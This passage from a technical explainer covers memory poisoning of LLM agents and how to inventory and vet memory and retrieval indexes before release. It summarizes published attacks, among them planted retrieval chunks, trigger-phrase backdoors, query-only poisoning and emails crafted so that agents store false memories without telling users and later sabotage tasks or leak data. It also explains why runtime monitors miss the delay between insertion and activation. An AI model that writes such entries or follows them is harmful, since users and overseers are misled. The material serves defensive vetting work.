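# Memory poisoning of LLM agents: what runtime monitoring misses and how to vet memory and retrieval indexes before deployment

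## How agent memory works and what it means to poison it

Memory poisoning is an attack on AI agents that keep information from one session to the next. The attacker gets text into the agent's memory, and the agent later reads it and acts on it, sometimes weeks afterwards and for a user who never saw the original. The attacker often needs no access to the model or its servers, because the agent saves parts of what it reads, and much of what it reads comes from outsiders through web pages, emails, documents and the output of other software.

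A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop with software tools. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against LLM agents, defines them as systems that, over several steps, interpret instructions, maintain state, observe their environment, select actions and use the outcome of each action to choose the next. An action is usually a tool call, which is a structured request (such as "search the supplier database" or "send this email") that ordinary software carries out.

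At each step, the model can draw only on its trained weights and its context window, which is the text it processes at once. *SOK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the window as a buffer of active tokens (the word fragments in which models handle text). The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any tool results so far. When the session ends, the window empties and the weights remain unchanged, so an agent without a further store starts the next session with no record of the last one.

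According to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, agents need memory because developers cannot rapidly update a model's parameters, while personal assistants, recommender systems and financial research tools all depend on what happened earlier. A larger context window is no substitute because, as Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, it improves recall within a session but its contents do not automatically carry over to later sessions.

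### What agents store

A memory entry is one stored item that an agent can load in a later session. Four forms are common.

Instruction and notes files are plain documents that the agent or its developer maintains, and the software often loads them whole. Extracted facts are short statements that a model draws from conversations and documents, such as a delivery address or a company rule on approvals. Records of past tasks describe the task, the agent's actions and the result, and some agents turn these into reusable procedures, or "skills". To produce embedded document chunks, a pipeline cuts manuals, contracts or web pages into passages and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A retrieval index is a searchable store of these chunks.

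Hu and colleagues divide agent memory into factual memory, experiential memory and working memory, which is the workspace for a single task. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) classifies stored procedures separately because they directly govern what the agent executes, whereas facts only inform its reasoning. Procedures are therefore the more valuable target for an attacker.

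A vetting process has to cover both the retrieval index and the agent's memory, because text from either one reaches the model in the same context window. Many writers would not count the index as memory. Fetching passages from an index to support an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation. Hu and colleagues note that it traditionally drew on static outside sources, while agent memory came from the agent's own interactions, but they concede that the boundary has blurred and that both use much the same machinery. For someone preparing a release, the practical difference is that a document pipeline adds entries to the index, while the agent itself writes to its memory.

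All four forms consist of text that a person can open and read. Hu and colleagues call this token-level memory and describe it as the most common kind. Lin and colleagues describe some systems that store memory in other forms. In one, every update modifies a matrix of numbers, and others save and reuse the model's internal state. A reviewer cannot read a matrix line by line, so much of what a reviewer can do with text entries would not work on it.

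### From write to use

*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, contains a compact formal description of the cycle. Let $M_t$ be the state of the memory after session $t$, and $\tau_t$ the record of everything that happened in that session. At the end of the session the memory system computes

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $U$ stands for any combination of extracting, linking and merging. Before the session begins, the system retrieves

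$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the user's new request, $\rho$ the retrieval mechanism and $c_t$ the text that goes into the context. It follows from the indices that whatever the agent reads in session $t$ can return from memory in session $t+1$ at the earliest. After that there is no upper limit. The scheme simplifies, since Hu and colleagues also allow for agents that write and retrieve continually during a task.

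When an agent writes to memory, it seldom copies the session word for word. It may follow an explicit instruction about what to store, save what the model judges worth keeping, or store a summary of the session. In the last two cases, the model writes the stored text, even when the idea came from a web page.

*Store.* While entries are in storage, the system may merge duplicates, resolve conflicts, compress old material or drop what it rates as useless. Lin and colleagues warn that when a system distils a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson can gain retrieval priority and look more authoritative than its source. They also describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agents in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agents rely less on the claim later.

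*Retrieve.* Some agents load memory without any search. Of the two agent systems that Dash and colleagues tested, HERMES copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, while OpenClaw looks things up only when the model calls a search tool. With document chunks and large fact stores, a search is unavoidable, and the usual method is embedding similarity. The system converts the query into an embedding $q$, compares it with the embedding $e$ of every entry by the cosine of the angle between them,

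$$\cos(q,e) = \frac{q \cdot e}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert e \rVert},$$

and passes on the $k$ entries with the highest scores, the "top $k$".

A two-dimensional example illustrates this (real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions). The query is (0.6, 0.8), and the stored chunks are A at (0.8, 0.6), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 1). Their similarities to the query are 0.96, 0.60 and 0.80, so with $k = 2$ the model receives A and C. If someone adds chunk D at (0.38, 0.92), its similarity is about 0.97, and the model receives D and A. C is unchanged but is no longer retrieved for this query. A poisoned chunk can therefore both supply its own content and displace a passage that might have contradicted it. The formula does not account for who wrote an entry or whether it is true.

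Which memories an agent retrieves also depends heavily on the query. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests where the attacker wanted the agent to take some action, agents retrieved the poisoned memory for 94–98% of queries close to the attacker's goal and for 13–18% of distant ones. An entry's retrieval exposure is the share of expected queries for which it appears among the results.

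When the agent uses a memory, the retrieved text joins the rest of the context, and the model bases its next answer or tool call on all of it. Dash and colleagues stress that a model processes its input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural mark separating instructions from data. A label such as "retrieved note, unverified" is therefore just more text, which may or may not change how the model treats the note.

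### What counts as poisoning

A poisoned entry is a memory entry or index chunk that an attacker has placed or shaped to change what the agent does later. This definition includes shaping because published definitions disagree about how much access the attacker has. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes memory poisoning as direct manipulation of the agent's memory. Dash and colleagues exclude that attacker and assume an outsider who can only plant content for the agent to come across. *MemForm* (2026), another benchmark, covers direct control of stored content. It also covers subtler interference, in which the attacker influences which experiences the agent retains or the order in which it consolidates them, and every entry might still be accurate.

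Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the store contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it. That is a reasonable test of the write path, and they measure later influence separately. An entry has no effect if no query retrieves it. Activation occurs when the agent retrieves a poisoned entry and the entry changes an answer or an action.

Memory poisoning is most similar to prompt injection within one session, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or email and the agent misbehaves while that text is still in its context window. For that attack to work again, the text has to be present again. Dash and colleagues contrast this with memory poisoning, which requires only one successful write. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by the co-lead of the software-security organisation's entry on memory poisoning,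 describes the core issue as an agent that "does not just process untrusted input, but carries it forward".

The two attacks overlap in practice, since injection is one way to cause the write. MITRE's *Memory*, an entry in the ATLAS catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, lists both direct and indirect prompt injection as ways to plant memories that persist into future chats. The broader entry, MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, also covers agents that reuse earlier messages from the same thread. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* separately covers documents placed where an agent's tools will retrieve them. Under the definition above, such a document becomes a poisoned entry once it enters the retrieval index. A poisoned entry can also be a false statement written like a company policy, with no instruction in it, so a filter that searches for commands may miss it.

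Memory poisoning differs from training data poisoning, which corrupts the model's weights, for instance by building in a backdoor that a certain input triggers. That damage affects every product that uses the model. A poisoned memory is stored outside the weights, in one deployment's memory store. It remains there even if the model is replaced, and removing it means deleting the entry along with any summaries or copies of it.

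### The gap between insertion and activation

The conditioning phase is the time from the arrival of attacker content to its first harmful use. During this time the system stores the content and may summarise or copy it. The term is not standard, and published models of the attack use different names for the start of this phase. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks an agent's actions before they run, calls it "injection". Other authors call it "write", "insertion" or "formation".

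| Model | Name of the early stage | Later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Write | Store; retrieve; execute; share and propagate; forget and roll back |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Insertion | Exposure and selection; interpretation and planning; activation and action; persistence and propagation; detection, containment and recovery |
| Errico | Injection | Hijacking; execution; impact |
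| Hu and colleagues (ordinary memory, no attacker) | Formation | Evolution; retrieval |

The three attack sequences differ in substance as well as wording. Errico's has no storage stage and fits an attack that unfolds within one session, although in his own example of memory poisoning, later sessions inherit a planted preference. Truong-Le and colleagues put persistence after activation, which suits malware that establishes itself after it runs, but a poisoned memory has to persist before it can activate. Lin and colleagues follow the stored entry most closely. The three analyses are compatible on the main point, which is that insertion and activation can happen at different times and in different components. Truong-Le and colleagues call this a recurring property of attacks on agents. Lin and colleagues trace a chain in which a manipulated web page becomes a memory entry, and "days or weeks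 later" the entry steers a tool call in another session, when the original page is no longer in the context.

This gap is the reason to inspect an agent's memory before release as well as its behaviour afterwards. A runtime monitor watches a deployed agent's inputs, tool calls or outputs and raises alarms. If it judges only whether actions are harmful, it has nothing to flag during the conditioning phase, because the agent has not yet done anything harmful.

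Runtime monitoring can still observe parts of a memory poisoning attack. A system can log the write to memory, with its time and source. Retrieval may also leave a trace, though *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes agents that retrieve through a logged tool call from those whose framework retrieves silently. At activation, a monitor can inspect the agent's action. Errico's specification intervenes just before an action executes, but Errico accepts that it mitigates memory poisoning without fully preventing it, because it works at the level of the session rather than the memory store.

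Build-time vetting means inspecting and testing the memory, the index and the rules for writing to them before a version of the agent is released. It is modeled on ordinary software practice. Yang and colleagues contrast conventional programs, whose developers fix the set of libraries and check each one before deployment, with agents that assemble their dependencies at runtime. Memory includes both content that exists before deployment and content added at runtime, so a team can examine every entry present at release but can only vet the rules for entries the agent writes later.

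### An invented example: the purchasing assistant

Employees of a fictional company use an LLM agent to buy supplies. The agent searches a retrieval index of 40,000 chunks from catalogues, contracts and purchasing policies, and each search returns the five top-ranked chunks. It also has a writable memory for preferences and lessons from past orders. The agent handles 200 sessions a day and, in a normal period, recommends Supplier S in 5% of sessions, or about ten a day.

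While comparing printers, the assistant reads a product sheet that an attacker has altered. The comparison is correct, but at the end of the session the assistant also stores a note that the company prefers Supplier S. Three weeks later, another employee asks for office chairs, and the assistant retrieves the note and recommends Supplier S. Those three weeks are the conditioning phase, and the chair request is the activation. The recommendation still looks innocent because Supplier S is a real vendor and recommending vendors is the assistant's job. The motive is also realistic. Microsoft (2026) found companies hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons that told assistants to remember them as a trusted source or to recommend them first.

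A write gate is a defensive check that decides whether the assistant's proposed note is stored in memory, held for review, marked "untrusted" or rejected. Provenance is the record of where the note came from, who or what wrote it and when, and which earlier entries it derives from; here it would lead back to the product sheet. A snapshot is a frozen copy of the memory and index, kept with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The company can approve a snapshot, compare later states with it and restore it. Counterfactual replay means running the chair request again with the note removed or neutralised, to see whether Supplier S still ranks first.

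Retrieval exposure applies to the 40,000 chunks. If every chunk appeared equally often, each would appear for 5 in 40,000 queries, or 0.0125%. A chunk that appears for 15% of expected queries has 1,200 times that exposure. It may be poisoned, or it may be the company's standard terms of purchase.

Long-window drift is a change in the distribution of the agent's behaviour that is visible only across many sessions. If the share of sessions recommending Supplier S rose gradually from 5% to 8%, the daily count would go from about ten to about sixteen, and none of those sixteen recommendations would look wrong on its own.

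## Listing the routes by which outside content enters memory

Vetting begins with an inventory of every route by which text can reach the agent's memory or its retrieval index. For each route, the inventory records who can add text and what permission they need, which may be an administrator's password, an ordinary login or nothing. Routes that look internal often carry outside content. The purchasing assistant's end-of-session notes, for example, can repeat a supplier's claim, so the inventory should list the supplier among those who can add text through the notes.

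### Four channels into the agent's own memory

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory, distinguished by what starts the write and what determines the stored content.

In an explicit write, the agent stores something because some text tells it to. An employee might ask the purchasing assistant to remember that one office needs its invoices by the 20th. In a policy-driven write, the model judges new content against a standing rule in the system prompt, typically to save whatever seems relevant. In a compaction-driven write, the model condenses the history into a shorter record when the context window fills up or the session ends. Some agents also turn a completed task into a reusable skill, for instance after a new workflow, a recovery from an error or a correction by the user.

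In an explicit write, whoever writes the instruction dictates the stored text. In the other three channels, the model selects what to store, so an attacker has to write content that the model will select.

The four channels cover what an agent writes for itself, but not the document pipeline that fills the index or direct edits to the stores. Dash and colleagues also exclude attackers who are users, and agents whose users share one memory store. The purchasing assistant has a shared store, so its inventory must cover routes that their study did not.

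### Why outsiders can use the channels

Dash and colleagues trace the problem to nine structural vulnerabilities: two in the model, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software.

The model has no reliable way to separate instructions from data, and it often cannot tell which source in its context a statement came from. When the purchasing assistant writes a note, it may give a claim from a product sheet as much weight as a statement from the head of purchasing. The prompts add to this problem. A write policy that asks only for "relevant" or "important" information, as OpenClaw's did, sets no enforceable boundary, and a compaction prompt usually does not ask the model to treat trusted and untrusted text differently.

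The software usually saves whatever entry the model decides to save, without checking it first. Trusted and untrusted sources share one context window. Outsiders can also influence when compaction happens, since a long document helps fill the window while the attacker's text is still in it. The software stores new skills without inspecting them. In this study, only HERMES refines its own skills, and it treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed, including any that an attacker introduced.

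A company that buys its model from someone else can do little about the model's two weaknesses, but it usually controls the prompts and often the software around them.

### How often the attacks worked

Dash and colleagues sort the attacks on these channels into six classes:

- With explicit command insertion, the attacker hides an instruction to remember something in a page or document.
- Conditional command insertion ties that instruction to a reply the user is likely to give anyway.
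- In salience-driven compaction poisoning, the attacker repeats a claim in different words so that the model takes it for an important one when it summarises.
- Policy-conformant fact injection uses a false statement that reads like an ordinary rule or preference and contains no instruction.
- In false precedent insertion, the attacker imitates the record of a successful past task.
- Skill-procedure insertion adds a step to a task that the agent then saves as a skill.

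The MPBench benchmark contains 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones across seven kinds of work, such as email, web browsing and running scripts. In each attack case, the agent performs a normal task with the attacker's text somewhere in the material. If the attacker's instruction is then in memory, the researchers open a new session, ask a related question and check whether the answer or action reflects the stored text. A second language model judges both steps, and the researchers compared a sample of its verdicts with human ones.

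The table gives the share of cases in which each agent stored the text, and the share of those cases in which the text influenced the later session.

| Attack class | Channel | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced later session | HERMES: stored | HERMES: influenced later session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Explicit | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Conditional command | Explicit | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
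| Repeated claim | Compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | Policy | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False past task | Policy | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Poisoned skill | Skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both stages. For conditional commands, this share is about 70% on HERMES and 9% on OpenClaw, although the two agents stored the text at similar rates. For plausible false facts, it is about 27% on HERMES and 0.5% on OpenClaw.

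Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how freely each agent writes and retrieves memory, and conclude that agents that do so more aggressively are more exploitable. HERMES retains entries more permissively and compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily help it reach. It also loads memory automatically, which gives a stored entry more chances to affect the agent than OpenClaw's search tool does. This mechanism is plausible, and the gap runs in the same direction in every row. But the two agents differ in several ways at once, so the comparison cannot show how much each design choice contributes.

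These percentages may not hold for other agents. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, and another model might store more or less. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark gave the agent the attacker's text in a block labelled as untrusted external data. A real agent would fetch that text with a tool, and it might arrive without the label. The follow-up question was always close in topic to the stored entry, which made retrieval more likely. In a deployed assistant, many queries would not retrieve the entry.

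### What prompt-injection filters caught

A filter against prompt injection does not fully protect memory, though teams sometimes assume it does. Dash and colleagues tested four such defences on their cases. The best, PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as its guard, caught 67.67% of the attacks and raised a false alarm on 1% of the harmless examples. DataFilter caught 23% of the attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless examples.

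PromptArmor caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable commands or other telltale patterns, but only 42.50% of those written like ordinary facts, past tasks or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning made its overall result slightly worse. Retraining another filter, PIGuard, raised its detection rate for ordinary-looking attacks from 18.34% to 46.66%.

Better training may narrow this gap, but part of it probably comes from the task itself. A filter given only the text "Supplier S is the approved vendor for office furniture" cannot determine whether the company approved Supplier S. It would also need information about who wrote the sentence and whether that person had the authority to decide, which the inventory collects.

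### Attacks with write access to the store

Published attacks differ greatly in how much access the attacker is assumed to have. Early work on poisoned retrieval assumed the attacker could already add texts to the index, and examined how much damage a few of them could do.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose target questions and a false answer for each. They reasoned that the retriever must select a malicious text for the target question, and the model must give the false answer when it reads that text. With five malicious texts per question added to a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions on one dataset. The paper's headline figure is 90%. The attacker could not read the store or query the model, and in the version that reached 97%, could not access the retriever either.

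Five texts among 2.7 million is a poison rate of about 0.0002%, but the rate is a poor measure of the danger because a query retrieves only a handful of texts, and the attacker competes only with other texts on the same subject. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the *PoisonedRAG* attack works only when the malicious texts outnumber the texts with the correct answer among the retrieved results. For the purchasing assistant, which retrieves five chunks, three malicious ones would always be enough. If an attacker planted five chunks among the 40,000 in the index, a reviewer who read 400 at random would have about a 5% chance of seeing even one.

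Write access can also be indirect, through text that someone else's pipeline imports. Zou and colleagues list possible sources of such text, including people who edit Wikipedia, run websites or post fake news, as well as company insiders. They cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

AgentPoison, from Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), plants a backdoor in the store instead of answers to particular questions. The attacker inserts a few example tasks that contain a chosen trigger phrase and end in a harmful action. An optimisation procedure selects the phrase so that any request containing it is embedded in a separate region, close to the planted examples. Requests without the phrase retrieve normal records, and the agent's performance on them fell by less than 1%.

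The attackers poisoned less than 0.1% of the store, equivalent to fewer than 40 chunks in the purchasing assistant's index. The paper's summary reports an average attack success rate above 80% on agents for driving, question answering and health records. Its introduction reports success rates of 82% for retrieving the planted examples and 63% for the attack from start to finish. The lower figure is the better guide to harm. The attack also works only if a user's request contains the trigger phrase. In a purchasing tool, that could happen if employees paste in text from a supplier's quotation, but an outsider cannot rely on it.

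Both attacks weaken when the memory system rewrites what it stores. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that AgentPoison was less effective against memory systems that extract and restructure content than against ordinary document retrieval, since rewriting may not preserve the exact trigger. The inventory should therefore note whether each route stores text word for word. The purchasing assistant's index stores exact text, while its notes pass through a model first.

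### Attacks through ordinary requests

An attacker may be able to poison an agent's memory just by sending it requests. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MINJA, which targets agents that save past tasks, retrieve similar ones as examples, and use one memory bank for all users. The attacker submits requests about a chosen subject along with a false reason for treating it as something else. The agent follows this reasoning and stores the result. Over repeated requests, the attacker shortens the explanation until the stored request looks ordinary but the stored reasoning still makes the substitution. When another user asks about the same subject, the agent retrieves these records and tends to repeat the reasoning.

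On average, the agents stored the malicious reasoning for 98.2% of attack requests, and 76.8% of victims' later test requests produced it again. One of the agents shopped on a simulated site with 1.18 million products. The attack redirected 77.4% of requests for one item to another when this agent ran on GPT-4, and 98.9% on GPT-4o. The shopping agent's situation is close to the purchasing assistant's. It stored only tasks whose results the user found satisfactory, but that safeguard does little if the attacker is the user who gives the rating.

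The conditions favoured the attacker, however. Memory started empty or with four records, and for the shopping agent the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones, so nearly a quarter of the requests were attacks. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes these settings as largely idealised and sets out to test more realistic ones. Dong and colleagues also varied the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100. Success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset but barely changed on the shopping site, from 98.9% to 97.8%. These tests don't show what would happen in a memory with thousands of genuine orders, and both shopping models are now old. *MemPoison* found that MINJA, like AgentPoison, is less effective where the memory system rewrites its entries, because the rewriting may drop part of the reasoning.

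The important condition for the inventory is that employees share one memory bank, because an attacker with an ordinary login can then write to everyone's memory. If each employee had a separate memory, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge.

### Attacks through content the agent reads

The MemGhost attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a login as well. The attacker sends one email to someone whose agent reads the inbox, and cannot question the agent, see its response or send a corrected version. The attack counts as a success only if the agent stores a false memory, says nothing revealing to the user and lets the memory affect its behaviour in a new session.

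To write the emails, they trained a small language model by trying out drafts on a local imitation of a personal agent. They then sent the emails through a real mail server and tested them on 56 cases held out from training. Agents read the mail either when a user asked them to (foreground) or on a schedule with no user present.

| Agent and model | Background: full success | Foreground: full success |
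|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded against either of these models, so a team that sees a few obvious injections fail has learned little about the risk from a trained attacker. MPBench's low storage rate for explicit commands on OpenClaw also reveals little about that risk, because its cases came from templates rather than a search for attacks that work.

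The researchers also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw, full success in foreground runs dropped to 1.8%, mostly because the agent now mentioned the change. It still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so someone would still have to read the report and delete the entry. In background runs there may be no message to read, because the software notifies the user only under set conditions.

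Zhang and colleagues assumed the email had already reached the inbox, so their results do not account for spam filters. They argue that such filters would not be enough, because a message from a genuine sender can still contain something the agent should not store. They tested single agents with text-only emails and did not follow the memories over weeks of use. The attack also worked when they replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a vector database, with a background success rate of 85.7%.

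Outside content can also enter memory through code that the agent installs. Cisco researchers showed this with MemoryTrap, an attack on the coding agent Claude Code. A user asked the agent to set up a software project and approved its offer to install the required packages. One package contained an installation script, which ran with the user's permissions. The script overwrote the agent's memory files for every project and changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context before each request. In the demonstration, the poisoned agent advised storing a secret access key directly in the source code, without warning of the risk.

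Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of those memory files into its system prompt, where they had high authority. After Cisco's report, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. In OWASP's account, one of the researchers involved calls this the right fix for that path. The change lowers the authority of a poisoned file, but a script can still modify the file. According to Cisco, Anthropic holds that scripts running as the user may modify settings and memories, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. A team that deploys such an agent has to list package installation as a write route, because the vendor trusts whatever runs on the machine.

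Project settings files have a similar problem. Check Point Research points out that Claude Code's project settings are an ordinary file in the code repository, so anyone with commit access can change them. Colleagues who copy the project then get the change too.

### Attempts outside laboratories

The best evidence of real-world use comes from Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct promotional attempts to influence an assistant's memory (the post's opening summary says "over 50"). The attempts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. All were real businesses, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to publicly available tools, including a software package that adds such buttons to a website.

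These links open an AI assistant with a request already filled in, and the assistant processes it as if the user had typed it. A rule that lets the agent store something only when its user asks would therefore not stop these requests. MPBench does not cover this route because its attacker cannot send messages as the user.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants stored the text or how many later recommendations changed as a result. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. The sample covers only links that passed through email, so the number of buttons on the open web could be much larger.

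Most of the other evidence comes from attacks that researchers ran themselves. Dash and colleagues refer to real-world incidents involving Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, but their sources for both are publications by security researchers. The laboratory work shows that the routes exist and can work reliably under test conditions, and Microsoft's data show that ordinary companies have a commercial reason to try them. Neither measures how often deployed agents are poisoned.

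### An inventory for the purchasing assistant

The table below fills in the inventory for the fictional company. It adds a price-comparison service, an invoicing agent that shares notes with the assistant, and a pilot version whose memory the company wants to keep. The last column lists the closest attack or observation for each route.

| Route | Who can write to it | Permission needed | Closest known case |
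|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogues and product sheets in the index | Any supplier whose files the pipeline imports | A place on the import list, but no company login | PoisonedRAG |
| Contracts and policies in the index | Legal and purchasing staff | Edit rights to a shared folder | PoisonedRAG, with an insider |
| Direct changes to the memory or index | Administrators, the hosting company, programs running under the assistant's account | Administrator or service credentials | AgentPoison |
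| Instruction and settings files | Developers and the installation scripts of packages they use | Commit access, or one approved installation | MemoryTrap |
| Requests to remember something | Any employee, or the author of a link that fills in the request | An employee login, or one click by an employee | "Summarize with AI" links |
| Web pages and emails read during a task | Anyone who can publish a page or email the company | None | MemGhost |
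| End-of-session summaries | Everyone whose text entered the session | Whatever the original text needed, often none | MPBench, compaction attacks |
| Lessons from past orders | Any employee who places orders, and authors of pages used in an order | An employee login, or none | MINJA |
| Results from the price-comparison service | The service's operator and suppliers who edit their own listings | A supplier account with the service | MPBench, attacker text in tool outputs |
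| Notes from the invoicing agent | Anyone who can get text into that agent's memory | Possibly no more than sending an invoice | A warning from a Cisco researcher |
| Entries carried over from the pilot | Everyone who used the pilot or supplied text to it | The pilot's permissions, which may have been looser | None |

It is safer to list the routes by working backwards from the stores than by starting from the features in the design document. A developer can search the code for every function that writes to the memory or the index, then trace each function's input back to a person or an outside organisation. As a harmless check, the team can put a different nonsense word in each source (a product sheet, an email, a tool result), run some normal tasks and search both stores for the words. If a word turns up through a route missing from the table, the table is incomplete. Finding no words is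 weaker evidence, since the model may not have saved that content in those runs.

Summaries are easy to overlook as a route because the agent writes them. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Cisco researcher Idan Habler uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data until the result looks like normal reasoning. A summary can do this. If the assistant condenses a conversation with a buyer and three supplier pages into one paragraph, a reader may no longer be able to tell which claims came from the suppliers. The inventory entry should therefore list all the sources that can enter a session, even though only one component writes to memory.

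Tool outputs can be mistaken for internal data. The company may have chosen the price-comparison service and pay for it, but suppliers write the product descriptions that the service returns. Scheduled and event-driven work is also easy to overlook. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that stays dormant until an event such as an incoming message triggers it. The assistant then processes the interaction and saves it to memory as a summary, extracted facts, a record of its steps or the exact text, depending on the design. If the purchasing assistant works this way, a supplier can trigger a memory write by sending a message, without waiting for an employee to open a session.

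Memory shared between agents is the hardest route to list, because its entry points belong to another system. Habler warns that an agent which reads another agent's memory inherits whatever that agent has picked up, and that poisoned content can spread to other users and to subagents, which handle parts of a task in the background. He bases this on experience with MemoryTrap and does not give a measured rate of spread. If the invoicing agent reads emailed invoices and shares its notes with the purchasing assistant, anyone who can email an invoice may be able to write to the assistant's memory, so the team has to add all of the invoicing agent's routes to the assistant's list.

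## Measuring how a stored entry changes later behaviour

To assess the risk, a team has to measure both how often attacks get text into memory and what happens once the agent retrieves an entry. What to look for after retrieval depends on how the entry takes effect.

### Fact, rule or precedent

A stored entry can give the agent a false fact to reason from. Suppose the purchasing assistant has stored a false note that the contract with Supplier R has expired. When an employee asks for the cheapest chairs from a contracted supplier, the assistant leaves out Supplier R, which would be correct if the note were true. In *Hidden in Memory*, models often treated an invented health condition, religious practice or financial problem as a real constraint on the user and changed their advice to fit it.

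An entry can also act as an instruction or a norm. A note that Supplier S should come first determines which supplier the assistant chooses, but contains no claim that the assistant could check against a contract. A preference attributed to the company has the same effect, because following stored preferences is one of the main purposes of a memory.

Finally, an agent may imitate an entry that describes a past success. The purchasing assistant might retrieve a record of an order in which it skipped the usual three quotations, bought from Supplier S and satisfied the buyer. The record contains no command, but the assistant may copy the procedure. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, call this tendency the "semantic imitation heuristic". The MINJA attack from Dong and colleagues also relies on it.

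A false fact changes the content of an answer, and a norm changes which of several acceptable options the agent picks. A false precedent may only make the agent skip a step, such as the quotations, and its recommendation may still be reasonable. A test that covers the final answer but not the tool calls would miss the skipped step.

### Why the agent relies on its memory

When the purchasing assistant retrieves the note about Supplier S, the note appears in the context as the assistant's own memory, without the product sheet it came from. Unless the system stored the source with the note, nothing in the context marks it as suspect.

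The model is also meant to use what it retrieves, since developers add memory so that agents will take preferences and past work into account. *Hidden in Memory* attributes most successful attacks to "contextual assimilation", in which the poisoned entry looks like useful background for the task. The model can follow such an entry and still appear to do what the user asked.

Usually the entry and the request do not openly conflict. An employee asks for office chairs without naming a supplier, and the note supplies the name. But a retrieved entry can also override an explicit request. Lin and colleagues describe work on "memory control-flow attacks" in which a sufficiently prominent memory did this, and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments. One plausible reason is that a note can be worded as a standing rule, which might seem to outrank a single request.

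### Memories planted by documents

The most detailed measurements come from *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), which tested six then-current models. The attacker controls a document that the user asks an assistant to read, such as a news article, a legal filing or code, and includes text intended to make the assistant save an invented statement about the user. The attacker cannot see the memory and takes no part in later sessions.

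The researchers looked for one wording that would work with any document and any false memory. One language model generated wordings, and another reviewed the failures and suggested changes. The researchers developed the wording on separate material and tested it on 700 pairs of documents and target memories. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to influence conversations, for instance by promoting a brand or a political view. In the other 200, it was meant to make an agent take actions such as sabotaging a task or sending data to an outsider.

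For the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the target memories and started new sessions without the document. Half of the new requests were related to the planted memory. Conversations lasted three to six turns, and agents worked in a simulated OpenClaw environment. They measured use on the full set of planted memories, including those a given model had refused to write, because some models would otherwise have had too few cases.

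The table gives the results when the model controlled its own memory tool. "Retrieved" and "used" refer to related requests. The "used" columns count only sessions in which the memory was already in the context.

| Model | Conversation: stored | Conversation: retrieved | Conversation: used | Agent action: stored | Agent action: retrieved | Agent action: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
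| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

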